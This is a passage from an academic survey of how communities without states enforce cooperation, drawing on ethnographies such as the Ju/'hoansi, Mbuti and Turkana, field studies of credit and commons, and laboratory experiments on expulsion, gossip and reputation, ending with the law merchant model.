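Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed 308 conversations to learn how people without chiefs or police enforce their norms. The Ju/'hoansi live in the Kalahari, and in the mid-1970s they got at least 90 per cent of their food by hunting and gathering. Wiessner recorded about half the conversations in four camps in Botswana in 1974 and the rest in two villages in Namibia in 1996 and 1997. Each settlement had 20 to 40 people. She took notes on everything people said during blocks of three or four hours, then followed what happened over the next days, weeks or months.

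Somebody criticised somebody else in 171 (56 per cent) of the conversations, while only 22 conversations included praise. Mockery, jokes and mime made up 22 per cent of the criticism, outright complaint 41 per cent and harsh criticism 35 per cent. The outcome of the criticism depended a good deal on whether one person complained or three or more did.

| What followed | Complaint by an individual | Criticism by a group |
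|---|---|---|
| No visible response | 27 | 39 |
| Group opinion turned against the offender | 0 | 44 |
| Offender made amends or considered it | 4 | 18 |
| Others told the critic to stop | 4 | 8 |
| Offender argued back | 6 | 2 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 |
| People refused to share or mix with the offender | 0 | 5 |
| Violence | 1 | 4 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 128 |

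Exclusion followed 14 of the 171 cases, or about 8 per cent, if refusing to share, leaving for a while and ostracism all count. This figure probably understates the importance of exclusion. People who had complained harshly were unlikely to share food with the target until they calmed down, so the complaint was itself a threat. Some people also withdrew their help without saying anything, which would not appear in notes on conversations.

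A camp this small can't easily replace a member, and the Ju/'hoansi took care not to lose one. Everyone present joined in the group criticism in only 43 of the 128 cases. In the other cases, some people sat quietly or talked about something else, so that the offender still had enough support to stay. The camp's most respected landowner held back in 28 of the 45 cases when present. Nobody punished people for holding back, in these conversations or at any other time in Wiessner's years with the Ju/'hoansi. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, by contrast, the threat of expulsion works because members also expel anyone who spares an offender.

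The Ju/'hoansi could manage without that second threat because criticising others did the critics little harm. Of 124 cases of group punishment, 11 had bad effects on the people who took part, such as tense relations or a pause in sharing, and 18 led the offender to reform or promise to. Any adult could criticise any other, which spread the work and the resentment. Men often let women raise matters that might have started a fight between men.

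Some offenders did have to leave. One of the area's best hunters, who was believed to have committed incest, went to live in the nearby hills with his family. Close relatives kept visiting and staying with him, and by 1996 he was a respected member of the community again. Villagers in Namibia refused to share with a family because of the wife's drinking and affairs and the children's behaviour, and asked Wiessner not to give them anything either. The family then moved to a larger settlement. When the wife died a few years later, the village welcomed her husband and children back. The people who drove offenders out usually lost little. Close relatives bore most of the loss, and some of them had kept quiet in the hope that the offender could stay.

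None of these people had cheated anyone in an exchange. The Ju/'hoansi mostly left such matters to the two people concerned, and individuals made 31 of the 43 complaints about neglected duties to relatives. Others hesitated to join in because they couldn't know why someone had failed to give. Only five complaints were about not working hard enough, although every camp had able people who produced far less than others. These low producers were less respected and had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. People who avoided them were acting more like Greif's merchants, who avoid a bad risk for their own sake, than like members of an agreed boycott.

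The Ju/'hoansi also had exchange partners up to about 150 kilometres away. Partners gave each other gifts, often with long delays, and took each other in when food was short. Either partner could have taken without giving back, yet Wiessner recorded only one quarrel over these exchanges. Fear of a boycott is unlikely to be the main reason for this, because news of criticism seldom left the camp unless it concerned sex or violence or made a good story. Wiessner describes most of these partnerships as affectionate, generous and respectful.

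She thinks that the Ju/'hoansi's methods wouldn't be enough in a larger society whose members moved around less. The methods sometimes failed even in small settlements. Alcohol and rapid change brought an enormous rise in homicide between 1993 and 2003, and offenders often faced few consequences.

### The dispute over costly punishment

In laboratory games, many people will pay to punish a cheat even when they can't gain from it. Some economists and anthropologists concluded that such punishment also holds real communities together. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) argued in *Reciprocity* that the field studies they cited didn't support this claim. People in small societies do punish each other, but mainly by gossip, ridicule, avoidance and joint action, which demand little of the punishers. Most of the violence that ethnographers describe concerns sex, and it tends to break groups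 apart.

Avoiding a cheat is especially easy for people who move camp often, but being avoided is also less of a punishment in such groups. When the anthropologist Frank Marlowe asked the Hadza of Tanzania what they do about someone who is lazy or stingy, the most common answer was "we move away from them". Among the Yanomamö of South America, who grow crops, people who leave their village also leave their gardens and depend on their hosts for months. Expulsion should therefore frighten the Yanomamö more than the Hadza.

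Guala's main example is Colin Turnbull's 1961 story about the Mbuti of central Congo. The Mbuti hunt by stretching nets in a long arc while others drive animals towards them. A hunter named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal to flee. The others insulted him and called a meeting, where Cephu claimed that he was a chief and deserved a better place. Another man quietly suggested that someone so important should leave and live elsewhere. Cephu's three or four families were too few to hunt on their own, so he apologised and gave up the meat. The others searched his people's huts and took everything they found, but later that evening someone brought him food.

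The offer to let Cephu go was a threat of exclusion, and it worked because at that moment he had nowhere better to hunt. The group recovered the meat and kept a hunter. But Cephu's families eventually left to join another Mbuti group, so his alternatives were better than they had looked at the meeting.

Wiessner found some support in her figures for the idea that people punish without expecting a reward, but Guala put the material cost to the punishers at close to zero, partly because he doesn't count a broken friendship or the loss of a group member. In a comment published with his article, Wiessner called six of the 124 cases costly. Three were about land, two about sexual behaviour and one about an ageing leader, and more than five people shared the cost each time. In the theory of ostracism, however, the main cost of punishing is the trade or help that the punishers give up. Guala doesn't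 count withdrawing cooperation as costly punishment, so his argument shows that people prefer low-cost sanctions, but not that punishers lose nothing in a boycott.

Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson replied in another comment that punishment can be dangerous. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sometimes sent young men to execute an offender, and in two recorded cases the offender's relatives killed the executioners. But they agreed with Guala that the more costly punishments are usually collective. Guala replied that nobody had properly measured the costs and benefits of punishment outside the laboratory. The economist Marco Casari added that people who seldom use costly punishment may simply have found something better for the particular case.

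Surveys of many societies show that harsh punishment is common, but provide less evidence about its downsides. In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) searched one ethnography for each of 131 mostly non-industrial societies for punishments for adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious and food rules.

| Type of punishment | Share of societies with evidence of it |
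|---|---|
| Physical, such as beating | 38% |
| Material, such as fines | 35% |
| Execution | 34% |
| Damage to reputation | 25% |

Garfield and colleagues conclude, contrary to Guala, that physical punishment, fines and execution are not rare in small societies without rulers. But they didn't try to measure the cost to the punishers, which is the point Guala disputes. The most frequent offence in their data was adultery, and sexual conflict is the one area where Guala accepts that people use costly punishment. They also note that ethnographers can easily miss gossip, so the 25 per cent figure is probably too low.

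They didn't count ostracism separately, and none of the five offences they studied is a broken contract, so their evidence can't show how often communities expel people who cheat in trade. It does include a case of expulsion from Tenganan, a village in Bali, where people who married outsiders or broke certain other taboos had to leave for good. According to an account from 1937, the exiles built their own village just outside the main gate.

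Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who commented on Guala's article, looked for executions in ethnographers' reports on 50 foraging societies and found them in 24. The victims were mostly people who frightened the group, such as supposed sorcerers and repeat killers. Only one society was reported to have executed anyone for theft, and only one for cheating over the sharing of meat.

In studies of ordinary wrongs, the victims usually act for themselves. Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield examined 444 transgressions among the Mentawai, farmers in Indonesia, and found no evidence that outsiders to a dispute punished the wrongdoer. The victims demanded a penalty, and other people often mediated. Christopher von Rueden and Michael Gurven reported that the Tsimane of Bolivia generally preferred reconciliation to revenge. They also described a low-status man with few allies who quarrelled with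 his neighbour and his son-in-law, then moved away, meaning to come back in a few months. The next day, the neighbour harvested his crop and the son-in-law burned down his house.

### Loans, stray cattle and trade credit

When a borrower doesn't repay, one identifiable person loses and has a reason to act. In 2009, Dean Karlan and colleagues studied how much a borrower's friends can add to the lender's own threat. Wolitzky describes their model, in which people who know both the borrower and the lender can vouch for a loan. If the borrower defaults, the friendships along the chain between borrower and lender end. The most that someone can borrow depends on how valuable those friendships are, and the least valuable friendship in each chain limits how much borrowing that chain can support.

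In a made-up example, Ann wants to borrow from Dan. They know each other slightly, and each also knows Bob and Carol.

| Connection between Ann and Dan | Value of each friendship | What it adds to the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ann and Dan: 2 | 2 |
| Through Bob | Ann and Bob: 5; Bob and Dan: 3 | 3 |
| Through Carol | Ann and Carol: 1; Carol and Dan: 6 | 1 |

Dan can safely lend Ann 6. He could lend her 2 without the others, and Bob raises the limit by 3 and Carol by 1. Bob would pay Dan up to 3 to keep his friendship, and Ann would pay Bob at least that much to keep his. Carol would pay Dan up to 6, but she can't get more than 1 out of Ann. So Ann couldn't borrow more if Carol and Dan became closer, but if Ann and Carol's friendship became worth 4, the limit would rise to 9.

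Vouching also gives Bob and Carol a reason to punish Ann, since they could lose Dan's friendship over her default. In an ordinary boycott they would have no grievance of their own. The people in the chain enforce the contract because they each have something at stake, and nobody outside the chain needs to hear about the default.

To test the model, Karlan and colleagues surveyed two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru, with several hundred residents. They asked each person to name up to ten people they spent the most time with, and to name the friends they had borrowed from in the past year. They used time spent together to measure the value of a friendship. Direct and indirect connections mattered about equally for borrowing, and how much an indirect connection mattered depended largely on its weakest link, as the model predicts.

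People may borrow from those they see often, which would explain why direct ties matter even without the threat of losing friends, but would not so easily explain why the weakest link in a chain matters. The survey shows who lends to whom, but the model assumes, rather than demonstrates, that a default ends friendships. The survey is therefore good evidence that third parties support loans, and weaker evidence that people are excluded for not repaying. Third-party support also fits the pattern in the Indian villages, where people who exchanged favours often had a friend in common.

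Ellickson studied ranchers in Shasta County, where neighbours had usually made no contract about damage by stray cattle. He found that they seldom sued. They put up with small losses, kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, and expected it to balance over time. If someone let the debt grow, neighbours might spread unflattering but true gossip, and then threaten the straying animals. If that failed, they could complain to officials or claim money, but going to a lawyer was close to a last resort.

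The ranchers' case is strong evidence that neighbours can keep order without using the courts, but weaker evidence for ostracism. The neighbours could not expel a man who owned his land, and when gossip failed they threatened force against his cattle. Most enforcement was between two people who would be living side by side for years, with gossip as support. The case fits Ellickson's idea of a close-knit group well, since information and informal power were widely spread, but ranchers could meet that description and still rely mainly on two-party enforcement.

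Trade credit comes closest to the deals of the diamond dealers and the Maghribis. John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff studied it in the 1990s among private manufacturers in Vietnam, who could not count on courts to collect their debts. They reported in 1999 that a firm gave more credit to customers who would have trouble finding another supplier, and to those it had dealt with for longer. Two-party enforcement predicts both patterns. Customers that a firm had met through a business network also got more credit, and this advantage lasted. McMillan and Woodruff took this as a sign that networks helped to punish defaulters, since a network that only provided introductions should matter less as the two firms got to know each other.

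They also found that suppliers often renegotiated with customers who had broken agreements instead of dropping them, so the threat of losing future business was weaker than in the standard model. Firms made up for this by checking customers carefully beforehand and relying partly on the wider business community. Exclusion by a group seems to have helped as a supplement to long relationships and caution.

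### School fees, wells and pastures

If a parent doesn't pay school fees, every family loses a little and no single family has much reason to complain. The group has to apply the pressure, so public goods are a better place than private loans to look for group enforcement.

A 2005 study by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty examined social sanctions in rural western Kenya. Wolitzky reports that areas with more ethnic diversity had less money for primary schools, worse school buildings and worse-kept wells. Miguel and Gugerty also read the minutes of school committee meetings. In more diverse areas, committees recorded fewer sanctions and less verbal pressure against parents who hadn't paid, and were less likely to urge parents to pay promptly or to ask the village chief to visit them. Miguel and Gugerty argue that people in the same ethnic group know more about one another and depend on one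 another more, so they can put pressure on each other in ways that outsiders can't.

The sanctions recorded in the minutes were exhortation and a visit from a chief. Neither excludes anyone, and a chief is a kind of official. The minutes show that pressure on defaulters was weaker where contributions were lower, but not which caused which. Weak pressure may have reduced contributions, or committees may have stopped pressing parents because they no longer expected to be paid. Wolitzky points out that the formal model assumes sanctions work within ethnic groups but not between them, which is what needs explaining.

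In a 2007 study, James Habyarimana and colleagues ran experiments in Kampala, Uganda, to test whether people cooperate more within their ethnic group because its members can punish one another. In one experiment, people decided how much money to share with someone else. When the recipient couldn't see who had made the offer, people were as generous to other ethnic groups as to their own. When the recipient could see, they gave substantially more to members of their own group. If people had cared more for their own group, they should have favoured it in both cases. Habyarimana and colleagues inferred that people expected members of their own group to be able to punish meanness later. They found similar results in a prisoner's dilemma in which a third person could punish the players.

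The Kenyan and Ugandan results support the idea that groups differ in how well they can enforce norms, but the results concern ethnic ties rather than group size. An ethnically mixed village of 200 might enforce norms less well than a single-group village of 2,000. If so, Ellickson's "close-knit" would describe what matters better than "small".

Casari's work on the Italian Alps, which Guala summarises, is more informative about size. Between about 1200 and 1800, villages in Trentino adopted written charters to stop people from overgrazing shared pastures. Casari compiled data on more than 200 villages. The charters forbade members to sell their rights to the common land and allowed newcomers to join only if a large majority agreed. Villages appointed guards, who kept a third of each fine they imposed. Villagers had to attend regular meetings, and a special local court settled disputes.

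These rules provided the conditions that the theory of repeated dealings requires. Members couldn't sell their rights, which made leaving expensive, and families who would pass the land to their children had a long future to protect. Meetings spread news about who had broken the rules, and the guards' share gave them a reason to catch offenders. Smaller villages and those in the most remote valleys were less likely to adopt a charter. This fits the idea that small, isolated villages could already manage with gossip and repeated contact, but small villages may also have had too little pasture to justify paying for guards and meetings.

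The guards collected most of their fines from outsiders, perhaps because villagers obeyed the rules or because neighbours preferred to scold those who didn't. The charters relied more on fines backed by written rules, and on limits to who could join, than on driving members out.

### Several hundred warriors

The Turkana of north-western Kenya are the hardest case for the claim that enforcement without a state works only in small communities. They number about a million, live mostly by herding and traditionally have no central government. Sometimes several hundred men gather to raid the cattle of a neighbouring people. Each raider has about a 1 per cent chance of dying, and a man who hangs back may still share in the benefits of a successful raid. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Mathew and Boyd report on 88 recent raids, in which the warriors in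 a party were mostly neither relatives nor people who dealt with each other day to day.

Mathew spent nine and a half months among the Turkana between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she recruited herders in a town near the ethnic border because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous. She interviewed 118 men, according to the news report *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011). Men deserted in 43 per cent of the raids, and 45 per cent involved conduct that the community could punish. Some offenders were tied to a tree and beaten. Raids still went ahead even though the threat of punishment did not prevent free-riding.

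The Turkana appear to punish deserters from raids mostly by force, since the reported penalties are beatings and fines. Excluding a deserter from the next raid would hardly punish him, because it would spare him the danger he had run from. The group could deny him other things he valued, such as help with his herd or a marriage, and there are signs that it might. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, studied what Turkana adults thought of people who leave punishment to others. She told them stories about an imaginary warrior and asked whether they would criticise him, punish him, refuse to help him or refuse him a marriage.

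In one version of the story, a warrior saw a coward on a raid and punished him. In others he did nothing, punished too harshly, or punished an innocent man. People disapproved much more of the warrior who did nothing than of the one who punished properly, and even more of the one who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also condemned a man who took revenge for a beating he deserved, but were more forgiving if he had not deserved it. The samples were small, between 38 and 70 people for each set of stories, and the answers are what people said they would do. Mathew found no reported case of anyone directly punishing a man for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to see, or that milder consequences are enough.

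The Turkana raid in large parties, but smaller groups punish cowardice. Turkana men belong to age groups, each made up of men born within four to seven years of one another, who herd, raid and attend gatherings together. A coward's own age-mates beat or fine him, but they must agree on it first. People regard a man who punishes alone, or from outside the proper group, as a wrongdoer. Each warrior therefore answers to men he will keep meeting rather than to a crowd of strangers, and those men enforce a rule that serves a much larger group.

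The Turkana age-group system weakens the simple claim that cooperation without a state needs a small community, but it doesn't overturn the reasons behind that claim. Hundreds of people can cooperate without a state if each belongs to a smaller group that knows what he did and will act on it. The age groups must also care about raids that benefit many people outside them, and the shared disapproval that Mathew found may be part of the reason they do. Guala accepted that sanctions matter among the Turkana, but he pointed out that agreeing on a punishment, carrying it out as a group and taking fines all reduce the burden on each punisher. Mathew thinks this is not the main reason the Turkana seek agreement, because they don't admire a man who punishes alone and bears the whole burden himself.

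## Laboratory tests of expulsion and gossip

Guilt, friendship and fear of a boycott can all make people keep their word, and these motives are hard to tell apart in fieldwork. In a laboratory, strangers can play a game for money with and without the power to shut each other out. Most of these experiments use a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much of a sum to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among the players, regardless of what each put in. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

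### Voting someone out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put 128 Brown University students into groups of 16. Every player received 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 rounds, and each dollar contributed to a group fund paid 0.20 to every member, or 3.20 in all. Without expulsion, players contributed 67 per cent of their money in the first round, 31 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the last.

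In the other version, players saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel anyone after every round but the last. If at least half the members voted against a player, he spent the remaining rounds in a second group whose members received only 5 dollars a round. Groups that had already played without voting contributed 83 per cent of their money at first and almost 98 per cent by round 12. Other groups played twice with the vote, and in rounds 10 to 13 of their second game every remaining member contributed everything. Average earnings, including those of expelled players, were higher in all 12 games with voting than in any of the four without.

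Each player who voted for a successful expulsion paid about one US cent. Because the players knew which round was last, even this small fee should have stopped the threat of expulsion from working if everyone was selfish. The players behaved as though some of them felt the slight pleasure in expelling wrongdoers that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen proposed. The groups expelled between one and five people per game on average, always including the lowest contributor. People who contributed more cast fewer votes against low contributors.

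Losing a member hurts a small group more than a large one. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) had 96 students in Bonn play in groups of six, for ten rounds with votes on expulsion and ten without. Each token a player put into the shared fund paid 0.6 tokens to every member. Voting was free, and in a full group three votes expelled a player for the rest of the game. If all six contributed everything, each would earn 36 tokens a round, while five full contributors would earn 30 each. If a group expelled a slacker who would have reformed, each remaining member therefore lost 6 tokens a round, much as the hunters lost by expelling Uurguu.

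The groups expelled 33 of the 96 players anyway, nearly half of them in the first two rounds. The members who stayed contributed over 80 per cent of their tokens in most rounds. The average was still around 70 per cent when expelled players were counted as contributing nothing, whereas contributions fell sharply in the games without voting. Earnings were also higher with voting, though the evidence for this was weaker. The published version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), reports that voting raised contributions significantly except in the first and last rounds. Four of the expulsions can't have been meant to protect future income, because they came after the final round.

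*Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019) found that many groups chose to allow exclusion even though it cost them something, and that contributions then rose.

Excluding people from social life can also make them contribute more at work. In a 2003 experiment on work teams by David Masclet, which Maier-Rigaud and colleagues describe, each period had a production phase followed by a phase that stood for social life. After the production phase, any one player could bar another from that period's social phase. Players contributed more to production when this was possible, whether barring someone was free or cost money. The diamond dealers' synagogue and benevolent fund gave them a similar reason to be honest at work.

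### Gossip with and without exclusion

All these players could see for themselves who had contributed. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) reports an experiment on people who had to rely on what others told them. The 216 participants played in sessions of 24, in groups of four that changed every round so that no two players met twice in the same game. Each player had 10 points a round, and the experimenter doubled whatever the group put into the fund. Everyone played three games of six rounds each.

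In the basic game, players contributed and then joined a new group. In the gossip game, each player could also write a note about one member of their group, which that person's next group would read. In the last game, the next group could also vote, after reading the notes, to make one person sit out the round and earn nothing.

| Game | Share contributed in the first round | Share contributed over six rounds |
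|---|---|---|
| Basic | 49% | 29% |
| Gossip | 60% | 50% |
| Gossip and exclusion | 68% | 71% |

The last figure counts excluded players as contributing nothing. Contributions fell from round to round in the basic game and the gossip game, but rose when players could also exclude someone. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that notes can make people hold back when they cannot act on them, because a player who has read that a partner is selfish expects to be exploited. Exclusion reduced earnings at first, because it left fewer people to contribute. By the last round, groups that could exclude players were earning more than groups in the other two games.

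Players sent notes at more than 80 per cent of their opportunities, mostly about people who had contributed less than the rest. But notes were free and no writer had a continuing partnership to lose, so the motive for silence in Ali and Miller's model was missing.

### Whether the expelled reform

In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, expelled players soon stopped contributing. This is weak evidence about their characters, because a dollar put into the fund of the group they were moved to returned more than a dollar in total only if that group had at least six members, and it never grew that large. Low contributors who received some votes for expulsion, but too few to be removed, usually raised their contributions the next round, so the warning did more to reform people than expulsion did.

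Players who were excluded for only one round gave more when they returned. Feinberg and colleagues found that excluded players contributed 2.86 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while other players' contributions rose by 0.26 over the same period. Part of this gap may arise because low contributors had more room to improve. Excluded players also knew that their next partners might read about them, so they may have given more to avoid being voted out again rather than because they regretted giving little.

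According to the economists Solda and Villeval, how well people cooperate after rejoining a group depends on how long the group excluded them and on what they think the others intended by it. Ali and Miller's theory includes the length of exile but not resentment.

Players cooperated less once the threat of expulsion had gone. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, contributions dropped sharply in the last round, after which nobody could vote. The drop was much steeper than in experiments where players had talked to one another or where high contributors had found each other, and the researchers concluded that the threat had kept players from learning to trust one another. Yet the same people immediately returned to high contributions in their second game, evidently because they faced votes again. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players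 could expel others only after the fifth of 15 rounds, and in one version they also voted after the tenth on whether to punish those who remained. The prospect of that later vote raised contributions until it took place.

*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (Kuwabara 2015) compared ways of enforcing deals in a simulated online market. It found that using a rating system could make people more trusting and trustworthy towards strangers afterwards, but binding contracts and repeated dealing with the same partner did not. Kuwabara argues that ratings leave enough risk for people to see their own honesty, and other people's, as a choice.

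### Strangers with and without names

An experiment in which people trade in pairs can test whether they punish only those who cheated them or also those who cheated others. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, placed 160 students at Purdue University in groups of four and paired them at random each period. Two honest players earned 25 points each, and two cheats earned 10 each. When a cheat met an honest player, the cheat earned 30 and the victim 5. After every period there was a 95 per cent chance of another (a discount factor of 0.95). Each student played in five different groups in turn.

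| What players could see or do | Share of honest choices |
|---|---|
| See only what their own partner did, without names | 59.5% |
| See what everyone did, without names | 58.6% |
| See only what their own partner did, without names, and pay 5 points to take 10 from that partner | 74.2% |
| See what everyone did, with names | 81.5% |

Information about conduct helped only when players could link it to a particular person, and even then they hardly used it to boycott anyone. When a partner cheated them, players cheated that partner in later meetings, but they largely ignored what a partner had done to others. The most honest groups therefore relied on two-party enforcement, although every member had the complete record of conduct that ostracism requires.

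They had little reason to do more in this game. A player who cheated Bob gained 5 points and then lost 15 each time they met again, which was one period in three. The discounted loss was 95 points. By the same calculation, two-party enforcement would be enough in groups of up to 58 if players recognised each other. An experiment with groups of four therefore can't test whether people would boycott a cheat when two-party enforcement isn't enough. Feinberg and colleagues' players, who never met the same person twice in a game, did act on other people's reports.

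Many players also paid to punish, which a selfish player would never do in this game. Honest players who met a cheat and had the option paid the 5 points in 58 per cent of cases. Those who paid were more likely to stay honest in the next period than those who didn't (76 against 47 per cent). Contagion requires cheated players to take their anger out on the next partner, and paying to punish the cheat seems to have kept them from doing so. But fines are wasteful. Groups that could fine achieved 65 per cent of the possible gain from honest trade, compared with 60 per cent for similar groups that couldn't and 82 per cent for groups with named records.

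Anonymous strangers were much less honest in larger groups. In extra sessions, Camera and Casari ran the simplest version with groups of 14, and 23.6 per cent of choices were honest. These groups played only once, so the fairest comparison is with the first two rounds of grouping in the groups of four, where 55 per cent of choices were honest. An earlier experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, with groups of 6 to 14 and smaller rewards for honesty, found only 6.3 per cent. These results fit the prediction that contagion weakens as a population grows. They don't show how fast ostracism weakens, because none of the larger groups had names or gossip.

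In the versions with public records, the experimenters supplied the records free. In the later *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, Camera and Casari (2018) let anonymous players pay either to learn about their partners or to create a public record of conduct. Players used both options heavily but cooperated no more than groups without them, since having the information didn't ensure that players would agree on how to use it.

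### Paying to report a cheat

The experiment closest to Greif's merchants is in *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement* (Hajikhameneh and Rubin, 2017), in which 576 people played merchants or agents. If a merchant kept 10 francs, the experiment's currency, the agent also earned 10. If the merchant sent the money to the agent, the agent then had 40 and could return 20 or keep everything. A merchant who got nothing back could give the agent a bad reputation, which all the agent's partners would see for the rest of the game. Nobody met the same partner twice.

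An agent gained 20 by stealing and lost 10 for each later trade he missed, the same proportions as in the invented trade. A report was free in half the sessions and cost the merchant 5 in the other half. The experimenters also made some honest payments vanish on the way, and the merchant couldn't tell these losses from theft.

| Chance that an honest payment vanishes | Merchants who sent money (free reports / reports cost 5) | Agents who returned half (free reports / reports cost 5) |
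|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% / 64% | 89% / 81% |
| 5% | 66% / 68% | 73% / 72% |
| 10% | 47% / 50% | 58% / 52% |
| 30% | 41% / 44% | 59% / 56% |

When payments never went astray, charging for reports reduced both trade and honesty. When payments sometimes went astray, the charge made no clear difference. Lost payments did more damage than the charge. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing a payment cut honesty to little more than half, perhaps because an honest agent could no longer be sure of keeping a good reputation.

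When reports were free, a 1-in-20 risk that an honest payment would vanish also made merchants 14 percentage points more likely to trust an agent with a bad name than when there was no such risk. When reports cost money, total earnings were as high with that risk as without it, even though the lost payments destroyed some of the gains. Trade declined over the 12 rounds in every version, roughly in step with the number of agents who still had a good name. Harbord saw this weakness in permanent exclusion.

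Hajikhameneh and Rubin regard their results as a lower bound on how well such systems work, because Ali and Miller found that permanent ostracism discourages reporting. But that finding doesn't apply here, since only agents could cheat. Every version of the game included reporting, so the experiment doesn't show how much trade there would have been without reporting.

Traders from different communities may know only which group a stranger belongs to. In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, Kimbrough and Rubin gave players no other information about their partners. When group members' dealings became known, well-behaved groups gained more from later trade and badly behaved groups gained less. The threat of punishment by a player's own group was enough to discourage bad behaviour.

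### From students to traders

The voting experiments made exclusion much harsher than it is in most trades. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' game, a free-rider among 15 full contributors gained 8 dollars once and then lost about 27 a round after expulsion. In the Bonn game, he gained 4 tokens and lost 26 a round. By comparison, Ann gains 2 by cheating and loses 1 a month. These results show that people respond to an overwhelming threat, but they are weaker evidence about threats barely strong enough to deter cheating, where group size and the speed of news should matter most.

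The experimenters also removed most of what makes exclusion hard. They fixed what an expelled player earned, so nobody could move to another town or sell to strangers. Players either saw contributions accurately or could send notes for free. They risked a few dollars, whereas a diamond dealer may hold stones worth more than his future profits. The largest group had 16 members, so these experiments don't test whether exclusion fails among hundreds.

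The players lacked the family ties, shared religion and long acquaintance that hold trading communities together. Strangers who couldn't talk to each other still voted out low contributors, so people don't need such ties to want to exclude someone. But in two of the experiments, people contributed more in the first round if the game allowed exclusion, before anyone had been shut out. They had presumably learned in schools, teams and neighbourhoods to expect exclusion if they contributed little, just as the players in Kampala seem to have expected punishment from their own ethnic group.

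Mehmood, Marinichev and colleagues studied real debts in a large illegal gambling market, where most people took part anonymously and no court would enforce payment (*Contract enforcement in a stateless economy*). More than 70 per cent of gamblers paid what they owed. In an earlier paper on illegal gambling, *Order Without Law*, Mehmood and Chen (2022) report experimental evidence that reputation was one reason people paid and took part. Giving gamblers more time also raised repayment, which suggests that some of those who missed the deadline were short of money rather than dishonest.

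## How larger markets keep exclusion working

In the invented trade, if Ann trades once a month with random partners, gossip keeps her honest only in a group of up to about 25 people. Yet people avoid traders with a bad reputation in the Diamond Dealers Club, which had about 2,000 members, and on eBay, which has millions of users. Markets this large use substitutes for gossip, such as a judge who keeps a list of debtors, a network of local clubs, a shop that takes responsibility for many suppliers, or a page of ratings.

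### A judge who keeps a list

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled an extreme case. There are infinitely many traders, no two ever meet twice, and nobody's conduct can affect a later partner through any chain of meetings. Left to themselves, they all cheat. Milgrom and colleagues then added a judge, the "law merchant", who has no police and can't force anyone to pay. A deal goes as follows:

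1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim who paid the fee beforehand can complain, at a cost of C.
4. The judge, who always discovers the truth, awards the victim damages of J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge keeps his name on the list for good.

Two traders deal honestly only if both paid the fee and neither is on the list.

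Working backwards through the invented trade shows why each step is worthwhile. Suppose the fee is 0.25, a complaint costs 1 and damages are 3, and the judge has ordered Ann to pay Bob for cheating him. If she pays, she can go on earning 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 a month, which is worth 6.75 today. If she refuses, her later partners will learn of it and she will earn nothing, so she pays the 3. Bob expects this, so he spends 1 on a complaint to get 3 back. Ann can foresee the complaint and doesn't cheat him, because she would gain 2 and then pay 3.

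A trader might be tempted to skip the judge's fee for checking on a stranger, since the checks mostly protect other people by making a bad name hurt a cheater's business. But the judge hears complaints only from traders who have paid, and a partner who knows she hasn't paid will cheat her. The judge therefore earns his fee even when there are no disputes.

If paying damages costs the cheat no more than the victim receives, the system works when

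(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ the larger of g and C.

In the invented trade, some award meets this condition as long as the fee is below about 0.78 and complaints aren't too expensive. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the population, because each trader needs only a yes-or-no answer about one person rather than knowledge of everyone else. Every trader pays Q every month even though nobody cheats, but nobody has to pay for complaints or damages as long as the threat of them prevents cheating.

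The system can work even when costs are high. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, a cheat earns seven times what an honest trader does, the fee is a third of an honest trader's profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. The system still works if traders' discount factor is at least 0.9. But it fails if traders find damages too expensive to pay, which may happen when their wealth consists of land or family connections.

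A judge with a list can also misuse it. Suppose he threatens to report falsely that Ann has an unpaid judgment unless she bribes him. The threat fails if everyone expects that whoever pays once will face new demands every month. If Ann pays, she can make at most 2.75 by cheating today's partner, and after that her good name is worth nothing to her. If she refuses, she misses a month's trade but keeps future trade worth 6.75, so she refuses and the judge loses her fee. The carriers in Barron and Guo's model could extort money from Ann because she met a new one each month, whereas she faces the same judge every month and he bears the consequences of his threats. Bribes from the guilty are harder to stop. A trader with an unpaid judgment could offer the judge a share of the proceeds from his next fraud to hide the judgment, and Milgrom and colleagues don't solve that problem.

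### Whether the law merchant worked this way

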